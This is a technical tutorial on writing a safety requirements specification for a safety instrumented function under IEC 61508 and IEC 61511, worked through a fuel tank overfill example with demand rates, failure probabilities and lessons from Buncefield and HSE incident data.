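# Specifying a safety instrumented function: safe state, trip point, response time and integrity level

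## What a safety instrumented function is and what its specification contains

A safety instrumented function (SIF) is an automatic action that protects people or the environment against one hazard in an industrial process. For example, a SIF closes the valve on a fuel tank's filling line when the tank is about to overflow. Oil refineries, chemical plants, paper mills and fuel depots depend on SIFs. The equipment that carries out one or more SIFs is a safety instrumented system (SIS). Engineers design the SIS from a safety requirements specification (SRS), which states what each function must do and how reliably.

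### Sensor, logic solver and final element

Three kinds of device carry out a safety instrumented function in sequence. The sensor measures a condition of the process, such as a level or a pressure. The logic solver compares the measurement with a limit and sends a command when the measurement crosses it. It is usually a programmable controller, although relays or pneumatic logic can do the same job. The final element, typically a valve with its actuator, carries out the physical action. These definitions come from the 2003 text of the process industry's standard, IEC 61511-1, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *Functional Safety* (2009). In the simplest arrangement, with one device of each kind, the function fails if any device fails.

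*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), published by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives model arrangements for fuel tanks. It is the final report of the Process Safety Leadership Group, in which regulators, companies and trade unions developed new standards after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. The basic design for a new tank consists of a level sensor near the top, a logic solver, and a valve on the filling line that closes automatically if it loses power. On an existing tank, the final element may instead be the supply pump, provided that gravity does not keep fuel flowing through the stopped pump at an unacceptable rate. Several tanks can also share one valve, which closes when any of their sensors detects a high level. One safety instrumented system then carries out several functions, because each tank can overflow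 independently.

The basic control system, the ordinary automation that runs the plant, stays outside this chain. On a fuel tank, it reads the level gauge and stops the transfer at the planned height. If the gauge sticks at 18 m while the tank goes on filling, the basic control system will not stop the transfer, and the protective function has to act. If that function read the same gauge, the fault that made protection necessary would also disable the function. IEC 61511-1 therefore requires enough separation that the basic control system cannot compromise the safety instrumented system. The two may still exchange operating information, and they may share a device if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. For fuel tanks, the Health and Safety Executive goes further and asks for overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauging.

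### The two standards and their editions

IEC 61508 is a generic standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industry. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, traces the generic standard to a dispute in the 1980s. Until then, safety logic had consisted of hardwired relays, whose behaviour engineers could follow and check. Many engineers distrusted the new programmable controllers because a software fault could stay hidden for years until an unusual operating condition triggered it. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, set out how to specify, build and maintain programmable safety systems so that people could rely on them.

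Manufacturers mostly use IEC 61508 to develop and certify devices such as pressure transmitters and safety controllers. Plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511 to combine those devices into functions for a particular plant. Lundteigen stresses that the required reliability level belongs to each function, and that the designer has to demonstrate it from the sensor through to the final element. A device's certificate therefore does not establish the reliability of a function that contains it. IEC 61508 has seven parts; the first four are mandatory and the rest are guidance. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* adds that the standard is also still used in niche applications that have no sector standard, such as nuclear sites that do not generate power.

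The second edition of IEC 61508, which IEC (2010) published on 30 April 2010, is still in force in early December 2026. IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 1 of the third edition for a first vote in February 2025, and the final vote closed on 13 November 2026. The catalogue record for the new Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still lists it as in development. Among other changes, the new Part 1 clarifies the scope regarding artificial intelligence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

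For the process industry, the current text of Part 1 is IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), as amended in 2017. IEC (2026) sells a package named "IEC 61511:2026", which contains the existing parts, including the 2016 text and its amendment. It contains no new edition, though a buyer could easily think so from the name.

### Between risk analysis and design

IEC 61511 arranges the work as a life cycle, with the specification near the start. A team first studies the process for hazards and estimates how often each could cause harm and how severe that harm could be. It removes hazards where it can by changing the process. It then allocates the remaining risk reduction among protection layers, which are independent safeguards such as relief valves, dikes around tanks, alarms with an operator's response, and safety instrumented functions. This allocation determines which safety instrumented functions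 the plant needs and how much risk reduction each must provide. The specification records the result, and detailed design starts from it.

Later phases refer back to the same document. Validation checks, before the hazard is present, whether the installed system meets the specification in every respect. An error in the specification can therefore pass unnoticed through a correct design and a successful validation. IEC 61511-1 lists human error in the specification first among its examples of what causes systematic failures, which are failures built in by a mistake in specification, design, software or procedure. It also calls for requirements that are clear, precise, verifiable, maintainable and feasible, and that are worded to help the people who will use them at any phase of the life cycle, including maintenance staff who may join the plant twenty years after the writers have left.

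### What the specification must contain

Clause 10.3.1 of the 2003 text of IEC 61511-1 lists 27 required items, in no very obvious order. The 2016 edition has the list in clause 10.3.2. Apart from some general entries, such as a description of every function, its software requirements and its interfaces with other systems, the items fall under five questions.

The specification of a safety instrumented function lists the assumed sources of demand and includes an estimate of how often demands will occur. A demand is an event or condition in which the function must act to prevent harm. The specification also lists the process measurements and their trip points, the values at which the function starts to act. It also specifies the plant modes in which the function must be available, since start-up, normal running and maintenance can have different hazards.

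The central entry in the specification's description of what the function does is the safe state, a state of the process in which the named hazard cannot lead to harm. The specification then lists the output actions, the criteria for their success, such as how tightly a valve must shut, and the logic that connects measurements to actions. It also specifies whether the final element acts when it gains power or when it loses power. Finally, it identifies any individually safe states that would be dangerous if they occurred together. For example, several vessels may each be safe while venting to a flare, but overload the flare if they all vent at once.

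The specification's only item on speed is the response time, within which the system must bring the process to the safe state. This time runs until the process is safe, so it includes the slow closing of a large valve as well as the milliseconds the electronics take.

The specification assigns each function a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability. It sets the interval between proof tests, the periodic tests that reveal failures not apparent in normal running. It must address common cause failures, in which one cause disables several redundant components together, and it limits spurious trips, in which the function acts when no demand exists. The repair time must be achievable at the site, given travel, spare parts and service contracts. The specification must also state the worst temperatures, humidity, vibration and electrical interference that the equipment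 will meet and, if the function must survive a fire, how long a valve has to keep working in one.

The specification states how the function must behave during bypass, on reset and when the system detects a dangerous fault in itself. If the function acts only on demand and has no redundant components, IEC 61511-1 allows either a move to the safe state or a repair within the time assumed in the reliability calculation. During the repair, other measures must provide at least as much risk reduction as the system did before the fault. If those actions depend on an operator responding to an alarm, the alarm becomes part of the safety instrumented system.

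Bypasses also need rules, because a bypassed function gives no protection. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises against any override while a tank is filling. If a site judges one necessary, HSE asks for a risk assessment, a time limit, an authorised signatory and a handover between shifts. It rules out overrides on the output side. By default, IEC 61511-1 requires the process to stay in the safe state until someone starts a reset. Otherwise, a filling valve could reopen as soon as the level dropped slightly, with the original fault still present. The standard also requires, by default, a manual means of shutdown, such as a push-button, that works without the logic solver.

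Lundteigen reproduces a newer version of the list, with 29 entries. The additions are a list of each function's devices by tag number, requirements for carrying out the proof tests, and the downtime that routine maintenance causes. The consultancy Kenexis criticises how industry applies the clause in a podcast series on it. It considers the specifications bloated and argues that trip points and measuring ranges are properties of instruments, not of functions. That is a fair point about a large plant, where one transmitter may appear on several function sheets and the copied values can become inconsistent. It matters less for a single function, since somebody still has to derive the trip point from the hazard and write down the reasoning.

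### Low-demand, high-demand and continuous operation

The specification also states a mode of operation, which depends on how often the process needs the function to act. Demands come less than once a year on average in low-demand mode and once a year or more in high-demand mode. A function in continuous mode works all the time as part of normal operation, as in many railway signalling systems. The 2003 text of IEC 61511-1 has only two modes, demand and continuous, but recommends using the continuous criteria where demands come more than once a year.

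The mode determines how to measure reliability. In low-demand mode an accident needs two things to go wrong: the process or its control system fails, and the function then fails to respond. The suitable measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), and the accident rate is approximately

accident rate = demand rate × PFDavg.

In Lundteigen's example, one demand a year and a probability of 0.005 give an average of one accident in 200 years.

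When demands are frequent, multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand no longer gives the accident rate. If a function fails dangerously once in 50 years on average and faces a demand every week, the first demand after the failure leads to an accident, usually within days, so accidents also occur about once in 50 years. Doubling the number of demands would hardly change that figure. The accident rate now depends on how often the function itself fails, so the standards measure high-demand and continuous functions by their dangerous failures per hour. In continuous mode, a dangerous failure leads to harm without any further failure, unless someone or something intervenes in time. A detected fault in a continuous function without redundancy must therefore lead to the safe state, and detecting the fault and acting on it must take less time than the accident takes to develop.

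### The example tank and its blank specification

The example tank used from here on comes from the Health and Safety Executive's first worked example on tank capacity. It has a fixed roof, a flat base and a shell 20 m high, and it holds 10,000 m³ when full to the top of the shell. Pumps deliver fuel at up to 1,200 m³ an hour, or 20 m³ a minute. Each metre of height holds 500 m³, so the level rises by up to 20/500 = 0.04 m, or 40 mm, a minute.

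Overfill is at 20.00 m, the top of the shell. Fuel would escape from a fitting in the roof, such as a vent valve or an open dip hatch, so this choice leaves a little extra margin and simplifies the arithmetic. The two other levels below are assumptions, because the worked example gives no normal fill level and its alarm height, 19.72 m, depends on a trip point not yet derived for the example here. The five minutes between normal fill and alarm follow the spacing in the second worked example, where the gap prevents false alarms from surges or from fuel that expands as it warms.

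| Level | Height | Time to overfill at full flow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfill | 20.00 m | 0 min | Health and Safety Executive |
| High-level alarm | 19.64 m | 9 min | Assumption |
| Normal fill | 19.44 m | 14 min | Assumption |

The basic control system should stop the transfer at 19.44 m. If it does not, the alarm at 19.64 m alerts an operator. The safety instrumented function has to work within the remaining 360 mm, independently of the control system and the alarm.

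A safety instrumented function has a specification sheet, and the order of its rows matters. For example, an engineer can't choose a trip point before knowing how far the level will rise while the valve closes.

| Field | What the entry must state | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The harmful event that the function prevents | |
| Demand | What can make the function necessary, and how often | |
| Safe state | The condition of the tank and its filling line in which overfill cannot occur | |
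| Output action | What the final element does, and what counts as success | |
| Response time | The longest allowed time from trip point to safe state | |
| Trip point | The level at which the function starts to act | |
| Mode of operation | Low-demand, high-demand or continuous | |
| Target PFDavg and SIL | How reliably the function must act | |
| Proof test interval | The longest allowed time between tests | |
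| Spurious trip rate | How many false trips the site will tolerate | |
| Detected faults | What happens when the system finds a fault in itself | |
| Bypass | Who may disable the function, when and for how long | |
| Reset and manual shutdown | How filling restarts, and how a person can stop it | |

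## Separating functional requirements from integrity requirements

A safety requirements specification contains functional requirements and integrity requirements. A functional requirement specifies what the function must do, such as close the filling valve when the fuel reaches a certain height. An integrity requirement specifies how likely the function must be to do this under stated conditions. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protection systems for particle accelerators, explains that IEC 61508 requires both whenever a safety function must reduce the risk from a hazard. The integrity requirement takes the form of a safety integrity level.

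### The definitions

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the likelihood that a system will perform its safety functions satisfactorily under all the stated conditions and within a stated time. The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) uses "average probability" instead, and a newer definition, which Lundteigen takes from IEC 61511, uses "ability". "Ability" fits better because no single probability covers all of safety integrity. According to a note in the 2003 edition, integrity depends on many factors that engineers can judge only qualitatively.

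The definition of a safety instrumented function has changed in a similar way. In 2003 the safety integrity level was part of the definition, so a function without a level was not strictly a safety instrumented function. The later text, which Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* goes through clause by clause, defines it as a safety function that a safety instrumented system implements, and puts the level in a note. An engineer can now name the function first and then decide how reliable it must be, which is also the order of the rows on the tank's sheet. The distinction between function and integrity looks settled, since IEC's 2025 draft for the third edition of IEC 61508-4 still has a clause headed "Safety functions and safety integrity".

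### Sorting the tank's sheet

The thirteen rows of the sheet sort as follows.

| Field | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Functional | It determines what the function is for |
| Demand | Both | The causes determine what the sensor must detect; the frequency affects the reliability target |
| Safe state | Functional | It is the result the function must achieve |
| Output action | Functional | It is what the valve or pump does |
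| Response time | Functional | An action that comes too late does not count as success |
| Trip point | Functional | It determines when the function acts |
| Mode of operation | Integrity | It determines which measure of reliability applies |
| Target PFDavg and SIL | Integrity | They state the required reliability |
| Proof test interval | Integrity | It limits how long a hidden failure can last |
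| Spurious trip rate | Neither | It is a reliability target, but not one for safety |
| Detected faults | Both | The reaction is functional; the share of faults detected affects reliability |
| Bypass | Both | The rules are functional; time spent in bypass reduces protection |
| Reset and manual shutdown | Functional | They are further actions that the system must allow or prevent |

*What was Said, What was not Said* (Jahanian, 2025), a guide to writing these specifications, sorts the requirements differently, putting hardware and environmental requirements in a separate class. The classification of several entries above also needs justification.

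Response time is a functional requirement, although it looks like a measure of performance. On the example tank, even the alarm sounds only nine minutes before overfill, so a valve that takes ten minutes to close would be too late even if it closed on every demand. Once the sheet states a response time, a valve that has become slower than the limit has failed, and this failure counts in the reliability calculation. Hodgins (2024), who trains customers for the instrument maker Endress+Hauser, describes in *Design and implementation of safety systems* how sites lose track of the limit. Operators complain that a reading bounces around, a technician adds damping to smooth it, and often nobody checks whether the sensor will still respond in time.

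Diagnostics, the automatic tests that a system runs on itself, affect both kinds of requirement. The system's response to a detected fault is functional behaviour, while the number of dangerous faults the tests can find is an input to the failure probability. The permitted repair time also connects the two, because the time assumed in the reliability calculation becomes a deadline for action. If the calculation assumed 72 hours and the spare part takes a week, the system or an operator has to bring the process to the safe state when the 72 hours are up.

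The sheet has no row for environmental limits. They belong with the target PFDavg because they are the "stated conditions" in the definition of safety integrity. A failure rate measured in a mild climate may not hold for a valve that freezes every winter. Hodgins notes that the manufacturer's safety manual defines the conditions under which its failure data apply, and that engineers often overlook these conditions. But if a valve must still close during a fire, fire is one of the situations in which the function has to act, so I would not leave that requirement to a note about temperature.

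The spurious trip rate describes reliability, but a function that often closed the valve without cause could still have a low PFDavg. IEC counts spurious trips among safe failures, which cannot by themselves stop the system from protecting the plant. That classification covers only the effect on the safety system. Stopping some processes creates other hazards, and even on a fuel tank, frequent false trips may tempt staff to bypass the function.

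### A failure probability refers to the specified function

IEC defines the integrity target for a function that acts on demand as the average probability that it fails to perform its "design function". This probability therefore measures how reliably the equipment does what its specification requires, not whether meeting the specification prevents the hazard.

Suppose the sheet for the example tank gives a trip point of 19.95 m and a response time of three minutes. At full flow the level rises 40 mm a minute, so the fuel reaches the top of the shell 75 seconds after the trip. The valve takes another 105 seconds to close, during which up to 35 m³ can escape. The function still meets every requirement on its sheet, and it would pass a proof test, because the tester would check for a trip at 19.95 m and a closed valve within three minutes.

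The probability of an overfill on a given demand has two parts:

P(overfill) = PFDavg × P(overfill if the function fails) + (1 − PFDavg) × P(overfill if the function works as specified).

With a correct specification, the last probability is close to zero, and the simple formula for the accident rate leaves it out. With the trip point at 19.95 m, that probability is 1. If demands come once in ten years and PFDavg is 0.005, the simple formula gives one overfill in 2,000 years. The tank actually overfills on every demand at full flow, once in ten years. Reducing PFDavg to 0.0005 with better equipment would not change that rate.

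The IEC standard gives some grounds for objecting to this separation, because its definition of safety integrity covers all causes of dangerous failure, including errors in the specification. By that definition, a tank with the wrong trip point has poor safety integrity. But the calculated PFDavg leaves such errors out, so a reader who sees only "PFDavg = 0.005" cannot tell whether the trip point is right. Lundteigen also warns that PFDavg does not take all types of failure into account.

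*Control*, a chapter in *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that used its ordinary water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that someone could arrange another source if the supply failed. When somebody shut off the supply by mistake, the closed line held its pressure and the alarm did not sound. The instrument worked correctly as a low-pressure detector, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

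Slides hosted by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) describe a more complicated case, the Boeing 787 battery fires of 2013 and 2014. The aircraft had a module that detected smoke in the battery bay and controlled fans and ducts to blow it overboard. When the battery voltage fell, the power unit shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, so the smoke could not be blown out. All the software met its requirements. Apparently nobody had considered that a burning battery would produce smoke and low voltage together. The slides give a predicted battery failure rate of one in 10 million flight hours and a record of two fires in 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

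### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

A random hardware failure results from degradation, such as corrosion, wear or ageing. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but if 20 of 1,000 similar valves stick in a year, 2% a year is a reasonable estimate for the next valve in similar service. IEC's reason for quantifying such failures is that they occur at predictable rates, though at unpredictable times.

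A systematic failure has a definite cause and recurs whenever that cause is present, so repair usually does not help. If the trip point is wrong, replacing the sensor, controller and valve will not prevent another overfill, because the error is in the specification and someone has to correct it there.

Duplicating the equipment does not help either if both units share a design fault and receive the same input. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which Carrone uses as an example, carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. In June 1996 the software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format that was too small for it. The back-up unit shut down, and the active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. Two units that each have a 1% probability of failure have a 0.01% probability of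 failing together only if their failures are independent.

Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, describes a systematic fault that stayed hidden for six years at a chemical plant. A gas valve on a reactor opened without a command, rupturing a vent line and releasing noxious gas. Investigators found that an interface card lacked one ground connection, so it responded to commands intended for a different card. The fault had been present since commissioning, but only a particular combination of plant conditions revealed it.

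In principle, a systematic fault has a failure probability too, since such a combination is itself a matter of chance. But to calculate that probability, an engineer would need to know the fault and how often its trigger occurs, and an engineer who knew the fault would remove it. Testing can in principle put a limit on the probability without identifying the faults, but Carrone considers the testing time needed for high confidence in software impracticably long.

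The standards therefore prescribe working methods to prevent systematic failures, and these become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. The 1995 draft of IEC 61508 that Brazendale describes recommended coding standards at SIL 1 and highly recommended them from SIL 2 upwards. It highly recommended formal methods, which use mathematical notation to specify and check software, only at SIL 4. IEC 61511-1 has similar rules for a general-purpose industrial controller that a plant wants to use at SIL 2 because it has worked well before. An assessor must show, among other things, that someone has tested the controller by deliberately inserting faults, and that it uses neither artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration.

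A safety integrity level therefore combines a numerical target for random hardware failures with what Lundteigen calls a level of effort for everything else. Nobody can show that the methods for SIL 3 produce software that fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Carrone acknowledges that if engineers cannot derive a software failure rate with confidence, they may be unable to prove that they have achieved the level they claim. Even for hardware, the IEC requires a minimum amount of redundancy as well as calculation, because failure rates and design assumptions are uncertain.

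### The Health and Safety Executive's 34 incidents

The best-known evidence on specification errors comes from *Out of control*, an HSE booklet first published in 1995 that analyses 34 incidents involving control systems. Jones describes how the collection began in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, a paper from HSE's Technology Division written about 1990. HSE inspectors gathered data on accidents and incidents that came to their attention, and analysts sorted an early group of reports under eight headings, from functional specification to decommissioning. The published analysis assigns each incident one primary cause and groups the causes into five phases. Brazendale reproduces the percentages, from which the numbers of incidents can be calculated.

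| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44.1% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20.6% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 14.7% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 14.7% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 5.9% | 2 |

According to Brazendale, some of the specifications were inadequate because nobody had analysed the plant's hazards thoroughly enough, and others because nobody had considered what a critical failure of the control system would do.

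The 44% attributed to specification covers both functional and integrity requirements, and integrity requirements probably account for most of it, though people often cite the figure as if it measured only functions that were designed to do the wrong thing. In the early group, Jones attributes more than 10% of incidents to poor functional specification, with unrecognised hazards as the typical sign, and more than 30% to poor safety integrity, typically a lack of back-up or safety devices. If both shares held in the final sample, its 15 specification incidents must divide into 4 functional (11.8%) and 11 integrity (32.4%). This split is an inference, and the two samples differ. Jones attributes at least 20% of incidents to operation and maintenance, against 14.7% in the published analysis.

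On this estimate, about one incident in eight resembles the tank with the wrong trip point. The larger group suggests instead that someone has to decide how much protection a hazard needs before anyone can judge whether the equipment provides it. A reliability target might have exposed a missing back-up, but it would not have exposed an unrecognised hazard.

The sample has serious limits. Inspectors learn of incidents that cause harm or that someone reports, so they miss specification errors that no demand has yet exposed. The cases involve control systems in general, not just safety instrumented functions. Brazendale says that the results are not statistically significant, although he cites software studies that also found specification errors to be the main source of faults. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share attributed to specification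 errors would run from roughly 29% to 61%.

Choosing a single primary cause for each incident also hides information. The familiar percentages count only primary causes, although FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that the booklet also lists secondary causes for 22 of the incidents. An incident with both a poor specification and poor maintenance could fall into either category, depending on the analyst's judgement.

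### Later evidence

The second edition of HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the incident analysis unchanged, and HSE considered its findings still valid despite advances in technology. HSE had also planned a successor with more incidents, classified according to IEC 61508, as Bowell, Cleland and Emmet describe in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The project produced a classification method called PARCEL, which Bowell and Johnson (2003) demonstrate on a single accident in *Using software development standards to analyse incidents involving E/E/PE systems*. They give no new percentages that would confirm or correct the 44%.

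Hodgins argues that systematic failures have not declined as fast as random ones since 1995, because components and diagnostics have improved more than procedures have. This is plausible, but he offers no data and works for a company that sells instruments and software as part of the remedy. He also describes the 44% as cases where the wrong equipment was specified for the application, which is a narrower problem than the missing hazard analyses Brazendale describes.

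When a system fails to act or acts wrongly, the PARCEL method has the analyst ask separately whether a setting was incorrect, whether the functionality was inappropriate and whether the hardware failed at random. Bowell and Johnson work through an accident in January 1997 at a gravel washing plant, where a programmable controller ran a mill with two interlocking screws. Three months earlier, a change to the controller's program had unintentionally made it restore power, after a power failure, to any machine whose switch was still on. A mechanic ran the mill to clear frozen material, a circuit breaker tripped, and the mechanic went back to work inside the stopped mill without turning off its switch. An electrician investigating the breaker switched it back on, and the mill started and killed the mechanic. This error would belong in the reset row of the tank's sheet, and even a perfectly reliable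 controller running this program would have restarted the mill.

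## Naming the hazard and the demand

Engineers start the tank's sheet with the hazard and the demand, because the later rows depend on them.

### A hazard that one function can prevent

A usable hazard statement names a specific event without limiting its causes. "Fire at the fuel depot" is too broad for one function, because fuel can also escape through a corroded tank floor or a cracked wall, and closing the filling valve would stop neither leak. "Overfill because the level gauge has stuck" is too narrow. A designer could meet it with a device that compares the gauge with the flow into the tank and stops the transfer when they disagree, but that device would do nothing if an operator sent a delivery to the wrong tank and the gauge there was working.

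IEC (2003) requires a description of each hazardous event, the factors that contribute to it, its consequences and its likelihood. The assessment must also consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets as well as normal running. For the example tank, which holds petrol from here on, the entry could read:

> During any transfer into the tank, including the first fill after maintenance, the level passes 20.00 m because nothing has stopped the flow. Petrol escapes through the roof fittings and forms a vapour cloud, which can explode and kill people on or near the site.

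The 2003 edition used "hazardous event" without defining it. The 2016 edition defines it as an event that can cause harm, but Primatech's white paper *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) points out that this does not single out one event. On the tank, the overflow, the ignition and the explosion all qualify. The overflow is the right choice here because a valve on the filling line can prevent it but has no effect on a cloud that has already formed. The rates must then be rates of overflow, including overflows that never ignite.

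The consequence belongs in the statement because it affects which other safeguards count. A bund, the wall around a tank that holds back spilled liquid, may protect the groundwater but does not prevent a vapour cloud. The consequence also affects how much protection the tank needs. According to the Health and Safety Executive, assessors before the 2005 Buncefield explosion would probably have expected an overflow to cause a fire that killed at most one person on site. Its guidance now tells them to assume that an explosion kills everyone within 250 m of the tank wall who is not in a specially designed building. If the site later switched the tank to kerosene, the hazard row would have to change, because kerosene is much less likely to form a vapour cloud but is very harmful to aquatic life.

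### The event, its cause and the measured condition

The overflow is the event, and an operator opening the wrong valve is one possible cause. The function's sensor measures the height of the petrol as a sign that an overflow is approaching, and detects neither the overflow itself nor its cause.

Measuring the level covers more causes of overfilling than checking for a particular cause. A switch that checks valve positions can detect a misrouted delivery but not a stuck gauge, while a level sensor near the top of the tank responds to the rise in level from either, and from causes that nobody thought of. However, the function acts on the sensor's reading, so it cannot respond to a rise that a stuck sensor fails to register.

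Listing the causes of a high level is useful even though a high-level sensor also covers unlisted causes. The list is the basis for the demand rate, and it can reveal a cause that would also disable the sensor.

### Finding the sources of demand

The Health and Safety Executive recommends a demand tree. The team writes the hazardous event at the top of a page and asks "how?" repeatedly, until it reaches causes specific enough to assign a frequency to. For each mode of operation, it considers equipment failures, loss of services such as electricity, human errors and external events. The team also has to consider causes outside the plant diagram, because a remote refinery may keep pumping after the depot has asked it to stop.

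The tree omits alarms and trips that protect against the event. If they are included, people are tempted to dismiss a cause because "the alarm would catch it", and the team may then miss causes that have no protection. A trip that protects against a different hazard can still appear as a cause. In the guidance's example, a vessel separates liquid from vapour, and a low-level trip closes the liquid outlet. If that trip activates unnecessarily, the vessel fills and places a demand on the high-level trip.

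Leaving out an operating mode can make the estimated demand rate much too low. Suppose a team considers only pipeline deliveries, although operators also transfer petrol between tanks once a fortnight. With an error probability of 0.01 per transfer, those transfers add 26 × 0.01 = 0.26 demands a year.

Three sources are enough to show the method for the example tank: an operator selects the wrong tank, an operator fails to stop the transfer, or the gauge sticks. A real assessment would add others, such as the refinery continuing to pump.

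### Estimating the rate

The Health and Safety Executive estimates how often a human error occurs by multiplying the number of times a year people do the task by the probability of error each time. In its example, a weekly task with an error probability of 0.01 gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year.

In this example, the tank receives one delivery a week, and a neighbouring tank receives another, which an operator could send to the example tank by mistake. An operator sets the stopping level for each delivery, so the control system does not stop a misrouted one. The error probabilities below are assumptions that add up to the guidance's 0.01.

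Equipment failures need a different calculation because a gauge can fail at any time, but the failure matters only while the tank is filling. IEC does not allow an ordinary control system to be assigned a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. A delivery of 7,000 m³ takes 5.8 hours at full flow, and the tank fills for about 300 hours a year.

| Source of demand | Calculation | Rate per year |
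|---|---|---|
| Wrong tank selected | 52 × 0.004 | 0.21 |
| Transfer not stopped | 52 × 0.006 | 0.31 |
| Gauge sticks during a delivery | 300 hours × 0.00001 per hour | 0.003 |
| Total | | 0.52 |

The total rounds to 0.5 a year, or one uncontrolled fill every two years. The figure for the gauge assumes that someone reliably checks it before each delivery. Without that check, a gauge that stuck on Tuesday would still be stuck for Friday's delivery, and the full 0.09 a year would count. The figure also assumes that the gauge is equally likely to fail at any hour, which would be wrong if it sticks only when the level moves. The human errors need no correction for filling time, because the number of deliveries already accounts for it.

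### How much credit the alarm can take

The alarm at 19.64 m gives an operator the chance to stop the flow before the trip has to act. The Health and Safety Executive allows a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for an ordinary alarm with an operator's response. Anyone claiming a lower figure must design and assess the alarm, including the operator, as a safety instrumented function. Even then, the guidance limits a function that depends on a person to SIL 1.

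This limit is reasonable even though pressing a stop button is simple, because the operator first has to notice the alarm among others, work out what is wrong and decide what to do, perhaps for the first time in their career. On the example tank, the operator has less than nine minutes to do all this, because the trip acts before the petrol reaches the top.

With the full credit, the demand rate on the trip is

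0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year,

or one demand in 20 years. This puts the function in low-demand mode, and the rate later helps to determine the required failure probability. The demand row should also record the 52 deliveries, the error probabilities and the alarm credit, so that someone can check them later.

The credit applies only if the alarm does not depend on whatever has already failed. On the example tank, the alarm needs its own level sensor and a second operator to answer it, and this operator must be able to stop the supply pump without using the trip's valve. If the person who failed to stop the transfer also answers the alarm, the cautious approach is to give no credit for that cause. The demand rate on the trip then becomes 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.21, or about 0.33 a year, more than six times the estimate.

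The 2016 edition also limits how many protection layers a team can count from the same ordinary control system. Primatech explains that the limit is one if the system's own failure started the demand and two if something else did. Each layer must be separate from the other and from the initial failure.

### Buncefield

The accident at the Buncefield depot north of London began with a stuck gauge. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator of major accident hazards, reports that Tank 912 began receiving petrol at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning, the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling. The tank had three level alarms, but all used the same gauge, so none could sound. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour cloud exploded at about 06:01, after more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion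 and fire injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves automatically. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without it, and after periodic tests the lever was either in the inoperable position or free to fall into it. The gauge fault had both caused the demand and disabled the alarms, leaving the switch as the remaining protection. A separate sensor protects against such a gauge fault, but not against a systematic failure like the one that disabled the switch.

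Sharing a sensor with the control system matters even when the gauge rarely fails. Suppose the trip on the example tank has a PFDavg of 0.005. With its own sensor, it reduces overfills from the two human errors to 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00026 a year. If it uses the control system's gauge, it fails every time the gauge causes the demand. Stuck gauges are the smallest entry in the demand table, but even with an independent alarm they would then cause 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003 overfills a year, slightly more than the two human errors together.

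IEC warns about this kind of common cause and adds that a team may miss it during the first hazard assessment because nobody has designed the protection yet. The team has to revisit the demand list once it knows which sensors, controllers and valves the function will use.

Buncefield's supervisors also used the alarms to control normal filling. They sometimes let the level pass the first fixed alarm and, when storage space was short, the next one too. This makes the alarm part of the control system, so an estimate that counts it as separate protection is wrong. If the operators of the example tank waited for the alarm on every delivery, there would be 52 × 0.1 = 5.2 demands a year on the trip, about a hundred times the estimate. Practised operators might well miss fewer than one alarm in ten, but the site could not claim a lower miss rate for an ordinary alarm.

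### What reviewers found in 15 real assessments

After Buncefield, fuel companies sent the Health and Safety Executive their assessments of overfill risk. The assessments used layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of each cause by the failure probabilities of the safeguards against it, much like the calculation above. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these assessments for the Health and Safety Laboratory, seven of them in detail. Most covered petrol deliveries by ship or pipeline.

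None of the 15 studies explained how its team had identified the causes of overfill, so the reviewers could not tell whether any were missing. The most common fault was copying figures, especially for human error, from tables in IEC 61511 without showing that they suited the site. Many studies also failed to show that their safeguards were independent. At Company B, for example, the gauge alarm and the supposedly independent high-level alarm appeared to use the same programmable controller.

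The estimated total frequency of causes ranged from 0.000235 a year at Company A to 11.8 a year at Company B. Company B made 192 transfers a year and Company A's estimate was based on only 14, but even per transfer the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

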